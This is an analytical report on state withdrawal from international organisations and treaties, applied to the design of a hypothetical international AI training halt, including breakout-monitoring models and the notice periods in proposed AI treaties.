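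One departure rarely leads to others, but a powerful state's exit makes further exits more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. Argentina notified the WHO that it would withdraw after the United States had done so, which fits this pattern, but a single follower is weak evidence of a trend.

About half of the states that withdraw eventually come back. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), an earlier article by the same authors, gives 40 per cent, perhaps because it covers a different period and counts a withdrawal from the date it is announced. By either figure, the Soviet bloc's return to the WHO was fairly ordinary.

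### Exit as a way of bargaining

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that exit is usually a damaging form of negotiation. A dissatisfied member first tries to change the organisation from within, through votes, money and diplomacy. If this fails, it threatens to leave, then announces that it will, and finally leaves. Each step makes the other members think harder about continuing without it. The two researchers find that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, and that about 90 per cent of threats to withdraw were never carried out.

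Carrying out the threat has to hurt the state that makes it, or any state could make it and nobody would believe it. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) lists some of the harms. After a country exits, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other states sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council.

The authors' clearest example of success is the American threat in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The United States wanted to pay less, particularly in relation to China. It got better terms and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. But the authors add that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform.

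The theory fits North Korea in 1993 well, since its announcement named conditions and led to talks. It fits the United States in 2020 less well, because Trump announced the exit on the day his ambassador delivered the demands. The Philippines does not seem to have been bargaining. Its government wanted to be out of the ICC's reach, and no reform of the court would have persuaded it to stay. North Korea in 2003 may have been both bargaining and trying to escape oversight, as it was restarting its reactor while asking Washington for security guarantees.

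The 90 per cent figure also does not show that organisations can ignore threats to leave. A state may stay because its government was bluffing or lost an election, or because the organisation gave way, in which case the threat succeeded.

### When a departure kills an organisation

The 2024 article examines whether withdrawals shorten the lives of organisations. It covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, meaning they stopped operating without a successor. It uses a survival model, which estimates how an event changes the risk of death in a given year, and controls for factors such as an organisation's region, purpose and size.

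On average, neither a withdrawal nor the number of states that left made a detectable difference to whether an international body survived. When a founding member left, however, the body's risk of ending in the following year was about five times as high (estimated coefficient 1.66). This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 times to 20 times, and it may reflect a common cause. For example, founding members left the Warsaw Pact shortly before it ended, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

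The paper also reports weak evidence that organisations survive longer after an economically powerful member leaves. The coefficient is about minus 37, which implies that the risk of death falls practically to zero. An estimate this extreme arises when no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. But the data contain only 100 withdrawals by powerful states, and organisations die at a rate of 0.7 per cent a year, so we would expect less than one death even if these exits had no effect. The safer conclusion is that organisations usually survive losing a rich member. Over a longer period, five of the 51 that lost one eventually died.

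What happens next depends partly on whether the organisation reforms and whether the state comes back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give an example of each combination:

- The United States announced its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003, citing reforms to its budget and management. It also wanted support for the war in Iraq.
- UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay for the time being, but the United States did not come back.
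- South Africa left the UN's food agency in the 1960s under pressure over apartheid. It returned in 1993 because its own politics had changed.
- The International Bauxite Association lost Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, and closed a few years later.

Regional organisations show some of the same resilience. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of how they respond to exits and threats of exit, found that the resulting changes often strengthen the institution.

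So far the WHO most resembles UNIDO, because its remaining members have raised their dues and cut its programmes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American absence may have made the Pandemic Agreement possible. That is hard to judge, because the United States had taken part in most of the negotiations before it gave notice in January 2025. The statistics are also a mixed guide to the WHO's future, because the United States was both its richest member and one of its founders.

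The League of Nations' history is a reason not to read too much into departures. Its membership fell from a peak of 58 states to 23 by the time it dissolved in 1946. Japan's exit weakened it, but the League had failed to reverse Japan's conquest of Manchuria even while Japan was a member.

### The cost to later cooperation

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tests whether states become less willing to join treaties with a country that has left a treaty they shared. The data come from the UN's register of treaties, which records 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral agreements from 1945 to 2010, but only 572 cases in which a state left while others remained bound. Schmidt keeps the 222 cases in which the state was the first to leave, because states that leave later may just be following the first.

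Schmidt uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare states that belonged to the treaty being left with states that did not, before and after each exit. He matches the two groups on their trade, their political systems and how much they had cooperated with the departing state over the previous four years. He then counts how many of the departing state's existing treaties each of these states ratifies per year. If ratifications in the two groups followed the same trend before the exit, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the exit.

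The remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties over the next seven years than the matched outsiders did. For a typical treaty with 25 members, Schmidt calculates 339 ratifications instead of 368, or slightly more than one lost per member. Non-members did not change their behaviour, although they would be expected to if exit simply damaged a state's general reputation, since they can see it leave too. Schmidt's explanation is that the remaining members take the exit personally and also bear its practical consequences.

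The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. Exits from security or economic agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects much more than exits from human rights or environmental agreements did.

This is a real disadvantage, but a modest one for a government that thinks its survival is at stake. It matters least to a state like North Korea, which few countries were eager to sign treaties with. The United States has more to lose, because it depends on other states to join the agreements it proposes.

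### How far these data reach

The statistics cover at most two of the six cases. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas leave out treaties with no permanent headquarters. The NPT has none, because the IAEA, which carries out its inspections, is a separate organisation. This excludes both North Korean announcements and the Iranian threats. The American notice of 2020 never led to an exit, and the exit of 2026 came after the main dataset ends, so only the Philippine departure can be among the 387 withdrawals. Schmidt's data end in 2010 and could include only North Korea, whose exit is disputed.

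Security treaties account for only nine of Schmidt's 222 exits, too few to support a separate estimate, so Schmidt relies on a case study of France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on stationing allied forces. France's relations with the other members suffered but had recovered by 1972. Leaving an arms control treaty to build the weapon it bans could easily provoke a stronger reaction.

Most of the recorded exits were also unrelated to any accusation. Canada left several bodies in the early 2010s to save money. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it could not spare $550,000 a year, and rejoined when its finances improved. Four countries left a Central European trade agreement in 2004 because they were joining the European Union. We can learn little from these cases about how a government behaves when an international body has just accused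 it of cheating.

A better starting point for estimating how often states leave might be all the states that a body has found in breach. In the nuclear field, VCDNP lists six cases of non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. But Romania's new government had itself reported its predecessor's breach, Libya had already agreed to give up its programme, and Iraq had just lost a war. The other three governments were free to resist and wanted to. Of these, North Korea left, Iran has threatened to leave, and Syria stayed but refused to cooperate. These cases are too few to give a reliable estimate of the risk.

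Any such count also leaves out findings that a body never made. If an organisation avoids ruling against the members most likely to leave, their threat of exit has influenced it without producing a finding or a departure to count. The findings on record will mostly concern members that were likely to stay, so exit after a finding will look rarer than it would if the organisation did not hold back.

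There is some evidence of this from the European Court of Human Rights. Stiansen notes in *Broadening the Margin of Appreciation?* that the court has faced strong criticism and threats of withdrawal from important members since the mid-2000s. Researchers found that over the same period it became less likely to rule against the established democracies whose support it needs. Yildiz and Yüksel (2025) argue in *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* that the court can hold back selectively on the most politically sensitive issues. The timing alone does not prove that the threats worked, since those democracies might have amended their laws to comply, or the cases reaching the court might have changed.

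The six cases in the table are biased in the opposite direction, since the table includes only cases where a state left or threatened to. They show how exit works but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Threats to leave also don't always stop a body from making adverse findings. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach three weeks after the country gave notice.

### When exit was cheap, costly or reversed

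States faced little penalty for leaving when no government was both able and willing to impose one. China's position on the Security Council protected North Korea in 1993 and 2003, and the League's members would not risk their trade or a war with Japan over Manchuria. The WHO cannot collect the money the United States owes it. Leaving was also easier for a state that could do without the organisation or replace part of what it provided. The United States could sign its own health agreements, and North Korea had built its most important nuclear plants itself.

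Iran would have more to lose by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it risks another attack and depends on Russian reactor fuel. After the Philippines left the International Criminal Court, the consequences fell on Duterte personally, and only once his successor had become a rival. Burundi's leaders, whose party still governs, have so far suffered much less for leaving the same court.

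Both reversals happened during the notice period, and in both cases someone had a reason to use that time. In 1993 the United States was willing to negotiate with North Korea, and in 2021 a new American president wanted to stay in the WHO. Japan's notice period lasted two years but didn't help, because no one had such a reason. States that return after leaving also often do so under a new government, but the Philippines has had a new government since 2022 and remains outside the International Criminal Court.

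The organisation itself did not win the state back in either reversal. But the Universal Postal Union did win back the United States, because their dispute was about prices, which the union's members could change.

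## How the threat of exit would limit a body that declares an AI halt

No international body now has the authority to declare an AI halt, though the UN Security Council could arguably order one by treating frontier AI training as a threat to peace. A state could not escape that order by leaving a treaty, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, could each veto it. A separate body with the power to declare a halt would need a new treaty, and Finke still treated such an agreement as hypothetical in July 2026.

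### What Washington and Beijing have said about limits

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to restrict its development. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the plan. Those descriptions mention an exchange of views and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no limits on training.

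Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the only safeguard Bessent spelled out was human involvement in military decisions, which would not restrict training. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

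On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, while a Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he rejected "globalist" regulation. Either version is hard to reconcile with American membership of a body that could stop American companies from training AI models.

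China sounds more open to international rules. Xi called for cooperation on safety the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for stronger safeguards to keep it under control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). But a day earlier he had warned against "fear-mongering" after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not propose a limit on training in either reply.

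### Four ways a threat to leave could weaken a halt

A threat to leave could weaken a halt even if no state left. The declaring body might delay its decision or soften its wording to keep a powerful member. The WHO did something similar in 2020 when it praised China, apparently to keep its access to Chinese data. If the body waited for stronger evidence, it could declare the halt too late.

Other governments might also doubt that the halt would last. If they expected a major state to leave, they would have reason to keep their own chips and training teams ready, and each would notice the others doing so. Similarly, the US government feared in 1993 that other states would follow North Korea out of the NPT.

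A state might leave after the body declared the halt, as the United States did when it gave notice that it would leave the WHO five months after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. The remaining members would have to decide whether to go on without that state.

Inspectors would probably lose sight of the state's programme after it left. The IAEA has had to follow North Korea's nuclear work from satellite images and published information since 2009. Images of a data centre might show its size and cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside were training a new model or serving customers.

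### When a state would leave: an illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state values the gain from resuming training at 10 and would count a catastrophe as a loss of 100. It believes that its exit would restart the race and add 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 5. It also expects penalties equal to a loss of 3. The total expected loss of 8 is smaller than the gain of 10, so the state leaves.

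The state would stay if the penalties rose to 6 points, because the total harm from leaving would then be 11. It would also stay if the penalties remained at 3 but it estimated the added danger at 8. In this example, one more point of perceived danger deters the state as much as one more point of penalty. That matters because governments have rarely punished a state just for leaving. A declaring body cannot impose sanctions by itself, but it can publish evidence that changes a government's estimate of the danger.

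The calculation depends on the danger that the state's own exit would add, which may be much smaller than the total danger. A state that expects its rivals to resume training anyway might think that leaving adds only 2 points. Even with penalties of 6, its total loss from leaving would then be only 8, so it would leave. Discounting by other governments can thus cause the exit they fear, because the less each state trusts the halt, the less it thinks it would lose by ending it.

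### When the body should risk a declaration

The declaring body has to estimate for itself how likely the state is to leave. Suppose that, compared with no declaration, a halt that holds is worth 10 and a declaration that makes the state leave is worth −30. If the chance of exit is *q*, the expected value of declaring is 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*. This is positive only when *q* is below 25 per cent.

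A state that wants to keep training therefore gains by exaggerating its readiness to leave. If the true chance of exit is 10 per cent, declaring a halt has an expected value of 6. If the state convinces the body that the chance is 30 per cent, the expected value appears to be minus 2, and the body does not declare one. The state can then keep training without leaving the agreement or facing a penalty.

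Every state that dislikes the halt has an incentive to threaten to leave, even if it is bluffing, so the body learns little from such threats. It learns more from preparations that a bluffing state would not pay for, such as an expensive effort to make its own chips, but these preparations also make leaving easier. Iran's withdrawal bills are weaker evidence of intent, since a parliament can keep a bill ready with almost no effort.

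Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. At that rate, the body in the example should declare a halt, because the risk of exit is well below the 25 per cent limit. But the count includes threats that worked, so the chance that a state leaves when the body refuses to give way could be considerably higher.

The limit also depends on how much the body values a halt that holds. If it valued one at 30 instead of 10, it should accept any chance of exit below 50 per cent. Threats should therefore work best when the evidence of danger is incomplete and the body is unsure whether to act. An early halt may also do the most good in these cases.

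The members could reduce the reward for bluffing about leaving by agreeing in advance on technical conditions that trigger a declaration. The IAEA's board showed some firmness of this kind in 1993, when it found North Korea in breach even though the country had given notice of its exit. But a body bound by such a rule would sometimes have to declare a halt that it expected a major state to abandon.

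### Gan's model of the response window

Even if a state breaks out, meaning it resumes forbidden training openly or in secret, other states may have time to respond before it gains a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time they would have. It models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind to determine when both would prefer to keep to it.

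The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer, and the follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month lead. Gan calls this the catch-up time.

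In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*), where *G* is the capability gap, *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. When diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, the formula gives a catch-up time of twice the original lead.

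Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan counts the window from the moment the follower resumes, so any delay in detection uses up part of it. In the main example the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the catch-up time.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after two years is still behind by the same amount, but it can do research four times as fast as at the start, so its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74 months.

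Monitoring has to make a secret breakout a bad gamble. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but 1.0 if inspectors find out in time and the other country restarts. Cheating is therefore better than complying only if its chance of success is above 68 per cent, since 1.0 + 0.68 × 2.2 is about 2.5.

Gan assumes that inspectors make findings at random times, at an average rate of *m* a month while a breakout is under way, because they would not catch a breakout on a fixed schedule. The chance of no finding during a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). To keep this chance at or below 68 per cent, *m* times *w* must be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the required rate of findings.

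Better monitoring also costs more. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times *m*. Since compliance is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost passes that limit between the eighteenth and twenty-fourth months:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Monitoring cost to each country | Would both pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
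| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

At this monitoring cost, the two countries need a window of at least 6.89 months to keep cooperating, and they have one until month 18.9. At half the cost, they can keep cooperating until month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause then remain, so the scheduled restart would come before a new breakout could succeed. At twice the cost, they cannot cooperate even at the start.

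If the leader needs one month to restart, cooperation lasts until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and with a two-month delay it lasts until month 10.9. It also ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause and can verify this, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because it becomes safer and worth more. Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause, would need terms that extend cooperation much further.

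### What these dates depend on

Gan presents the dates as an illustration, not a forecast. Some inputs, including the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. The lag is close to Finke's figure of about seven months between the United States and China. The payoffs have less support, and Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The cost of monitoring is also invented, though it greatly affects the result.

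In this model, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time under the minimum monitoring needed to deter it. Governments comply because compliance is worth at least as much to them as the gamble, so one that valued victory a little more highly would cheat. To hold the chance of success to 10 per cent over a 12-month window, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings a month. At the rate Gan uses, this would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, over three times what it gains from cooperating.

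The model also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited all 36 months would still be first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for instance to gain a military advantage. Otherwise, the countries have more time than the model suggests.

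Rivals closer in computing power would have less time. A follower that matched the leader's computing power but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline cost, such a pair could not agree to pause at all, though they could at half that cost. American limits on chip sales to China might therefore help keep the response window open. But if the leader were too dominant, and expected to win 55 per cent of the strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the date would fall to month 10.8.

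The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. The chance is much higher in the model's simulation, at 80 per cent for a race from the start of the pause. Facing that risk, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join it, so monitoring could not deter a breakout. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

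Fear of catastrophe gives governments a reason to stop training, but it also makes them less willing to resume it if another state breaks out. A lower estimate of the danger does not necessarily help sustain cooperation. When Gan lowers the assumed risk from full-speed development from 75 per cent to 25 per cent, cooperation is worth so little that at the baseline cost it lasts only until month 0.1.

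### What changes when a state leaves openly

Gan models secret advances, but when a state gives notice of withdrawal, there is no detection delay. Other states then need only enough time to restart AI development before the withdrawing state catches up.

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would take five months to discover a secret breakout and the leader would then take two months to restart, for a total of seven months. If the follower broke out at month 18, it would need 7.10 months to catch up, so the leader would restart barely in time. If it broke out at month 24, the leader would restart more than a month too late. If the follower instead left openly and resumed at once, the leader would have about five months to spare at month 18 and almost four at month 24.

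A three-month notice period would give the leader more time if the departing state observed it. At month 18, the notice would add only a little over two months, because the follower's computing power would keep growing while it waited.

Under Gan's payoffs, leaving openly is also a poor choice if the others are sure to respond. The departing state would end up in a race, worth 1.0, instead of cooperation, worth 2.5. It would gain only if the others hesitated. So early detection would matter less than the others' willingness to act, and the slow response to North Korea's exit in 2003 gives little reason for confidence that they would act promptly.

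The response in Gan's model is also to resume training, which ends the halt. This may protect the leader's position, but it brings back the danger the halt was meant to prevent. The remaining states could instead try to slow the departing one by restricting its supply of chips and guarding their research more closely. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. These measures would give states more time to negotiate, but would not be enough to sustain a long halt without the departing state.

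They would also work only against a state that is behind in AI. If the leading state left, it would already be ahead, so the others could not wait for it to catch up. Gan does not calculate how long they would have, but assumes a 12-month window in the main example. The United States is the hardest case for a declaring body, since it leads in AI, has left more international organisations than most states and could veto any action by the Security Council.

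If a state left openly, other states would know that it was free to train but, without inspections, might not know how far it had got. They would be inclined to restart their own training early as a precaution. A state could also follow Iran's example and shut inspectors out without leaving. The body would then be less likely to reach a finding, and other governments would have no exit notice to respond to.

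### Why a right to leave may still be worth having

As with other treaties, states may refuse to join an AI agreement unless they have a right to leave. Finke adds that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that governments become more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. In the scenario Finke considers, members cannot shut down each other's training and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

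Gan's model strengthens this argument. A government that wants to resume training can leave openly or cheat, and other governments have more time to respond if it leaves openly. A lawful way to leave could therefore make the halt safer if it persuaded some governments to announce their plans. It would mostly attract governments that had come to think the danger was exaggerated. A government seeking a decisive advantage would still have good reason to train in secret.

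The prospect of exit can also be a check on the declaring body. Its experts could be wrong, and an unnecessary halt would delay medical and economic benefits. A body that risks losing members has a reason to explain its evidence and keep the halt no broader than necessary. The insurance theory of exit clauses predicts this moderation. But the body may make the same concessions to a state that is bluffing about leaving.

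A declaration can still be valuable even if a state ignores it or leaves the body. The remaining governments learn that a technical body considers the danger serious, and they can restrict training at home or prepare for an accident. Legislators and voters in the departing state learn this too, and may press their government to rejoin. But such information often takes time to have an effect, as it did after the WHO's COVID-19 declaration.

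### Whether a halt for everyone provokes less exit

A declaration of a general halt should be easier for states to accept than an adverse finding. It involves no finding of wrongdoing, so a government can comply without admitting a breach. It also prevents a state's rivals from moving ahead, whereas a country found in breach must give something up while its competitors carry on.

The record gives this some support. In the year after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, only one of its more than 190 members gave notice that it would leave, and that government complained that the declaration had come too late. Of the three governments that the IAEA found in breach and that were free to resist, one announced it was leaving the NPT. But the WHO's declaration did not require any country to give up something it valued, whereas an AI halt would require the leading states to stop work they consider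 vital to their economies and security.

A general halt also gives states an incentive to leave that a finding against one state does not, because a state that leaves can advance while its rivals stand still. The better its rivals comply, the more it gains until they respond. The burden differs between states, too. Companies in the leading state lose the most valuable work, while a state that is behind has to accept staying behind for as long as the halt lasts.

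The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that nearly every country can accept a common restriction. But industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI system.

A general halt would probably prompt fewer states to leave than an adverse finding would at first, while the evidence is fresh and no state has been singled out. The temptation to leave may then grow, because each month's new chips would let a state that resumed training advance faster. Inspectors would also have to report any state they caught training in secret, so the body might later have to make an adverse finding to enforce a halt it had declared without accusing anyone.

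## Withdrawal terms in proposed AI agreements

Three published proposals for an AI halt would let a member leave on four, six or twelve months' notice. Only the twelve-month proposal requires a departing state to give up its AI chips.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a full draft agreement in fifteen articles. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the estimated total for DeepSeek's R1 model. Members would also have to keep in monitored facilities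 any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article XV takes its withdrawal test from the NPT. A member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardized its supreme interests, and must give twelve months' notice to the agreement's technical body. Unlike the NPT, the article does not require the member to explain what the events were or to notify the Security Council, so other governments would have no stated reasons to dispute.

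The main safeguard applies during the twelve months, when the withdrawing state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either place its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the agreement's Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

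The duty avoids a gap in the NPT, which has no provision for a departing member's reactors and nuclear material. It also gives other governments grounds for penalties, which they have rarely imposed on a state just for leaving. A state that kept its chips would break Article XV while still a member, and would remain responsible for that breach after leaving.

Article XII backs this duty by letting any member take "Protective Actions" against any state if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the threat has gone. The member must publicly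 identify its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Under Article XV, members may still take all these measures against a state that has withdrawn.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former member. The precedent gives weak support for using force, because the Security Council was responding to a nuclear test and did not authorise an attack. The legal basis for force is also doubtful, because their draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Members would also promise not to retaliate against proportionate action, but a state that had left could argue that its promise had lapsed.

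### How the draft changed

MIRI's text first appeared in 2025 as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, a new world agency would oversee a member's withdrawal. Its Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority vote.

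By November 2025 MIRI had replaced this with a council, initially made up of the United States and China, that would act only by unanimity. MIRI kept the supreme interests test, the twelve months' notice and the duty to give up chips. Its *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the same notice period and duty to cooperate.

The new council nevertheless makes Article XV much weaker against the two leading powers. In the original version, a majority could have decided where American chips should go, or found the United States in breach for keeping them. In the later version, the United States could block both decisions, because nothing in Article XV removes a departing state from the council. China could do the same. Article XII partly makes up for this by letting a member act without the council's approval. But the council reviews the action afterwards, and if the United States or China took it,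 that country could veto a finding that it had gone too far.

Other members also lost protection, because the later version lets the council amend the agreement for everyone, whereas any member could block an amendment in the original. The insurance theory of exit clauses predicts that states in this position will want an easy way out, but here they would lose their chips if they left. A middle-sized power might refuse to join on these terms, but then it could not normally buy AI chips, and Article XII would still apply to it.

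### Finke's four months

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a hypothetical AI agreement between the NATO countries and China. Finke assumes that some states outside the agreement have a small but real capacity to develop frontier AI, and that one of them obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free to resume training in time to stay ahead, so the notice period should be no longer than construction takes. The fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

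The result depends heavily on the choice of data centre. Finke also reports that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve months, and the same reasoning would then give MIRI's notice period. Members would also have to detect the construction and give notice as soon as it began. If they took two months to do so, the outsider would finish building two months before they could restart, though it would still have to train a model.

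The derivation also assumes a high limit on training, roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. MIRI's limit is far lower, at 10^24 operations. By the estimate in its annotated draft, 16 H100s would take two years to perform that many, so about 390 of them, worth some $12 million at 2025 prices, could do it in a month. An outsider could pass that limit without building a frontier data centre, and construction time would then be a poor guide to when members were in danger.

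Four months is fairly short by the standards of existing agreements. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice. Several major arms control treaties require less, however. (Finke lists the NPT's period as six months, but the treaty requires three.)

A third proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), falls between Finke's and MIRI's. It has the same supreme interests test and requires a state to give the UN Secretary-General six months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events. The withdrawal clause does not mention chips or later inspection, so a state could leave with its computing power intact.

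| Agreement or proposal | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | Three months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke | Four months |
| START (American and Soviet nuclear forces, 1991) | Six months |
| Miotti | Six months |
| Outer Space Treaty | One year |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year, after an initial three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months, or until any armed conflict the state is in has ended |
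| Scher and colleagues | Twelve months, with removal of chips |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after a minimum term |

Governments have been willing to accept these notice periods, but an AI halt may need more or less notice. Finke also limits the agreement to five years, with a possible two-year extension, so a dissatisfied member could wait for it to end. MIRI's agreement has no end date. Supporters of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, regard sudden withdrawals as a serious danger for a halt that lasts decades. They have often seen such arrangements break down in their wargames, and they favour measures that make leaving harder.

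Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. In support, Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from other arms control treaties. But the naval treaty let its parties leave after a minimum term, so it is better evidence for a guaranteed period of membership than for a treaty with no exit.

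Without the clause, a member would also have to rely on the general law of treaties. If an outside rival appeared later, the member might invoke the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances, which Iran has also cited. Finke considers this a likely use of the rule. However, the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who omitted the clause because there was no outside rival would surely have considered that one might appear.

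### Why the proposals disagree

A long notice period, such as a year, protects the remaining members by giving them time to remove the departing state's chips and check its facilities. It also gives that state's government a chance to change its mind. But a member that faces a rival outside the agreement is protected by short notice, because the rival does not have to wait.

Among members that obey the rules, the length of the notice period matters less than it seems to. If one state gives notice and the others do so the next day, they are all free to leave within a day of each other, whether the period is four months or twelve. If a member cheats, the others may not have to wait out the notice period. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend a treaty after a material breach that radically changes every party's position, and secret training during a halt would probably qualify.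 A long notice period is therefore most dangerous for a member that is racing a non-member.

In a post on states that refuse to join an AI agreement, MIRI proposes mainly to deny them chips. It argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could control the supply. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced ones. If a state outside the agreement still began a dangerous project, members could use sanctions and eventually force against it.

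But under Article XV, a member could not lawfully respond by leaving to train its own AI, because it would have to give up its chips first. MIRI concedes in its post that members with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop an outsider. Such a member could do this lawfully under Finke's clause, but under MIRI's draft it would have to either try to stop the outsider or break the agreement.

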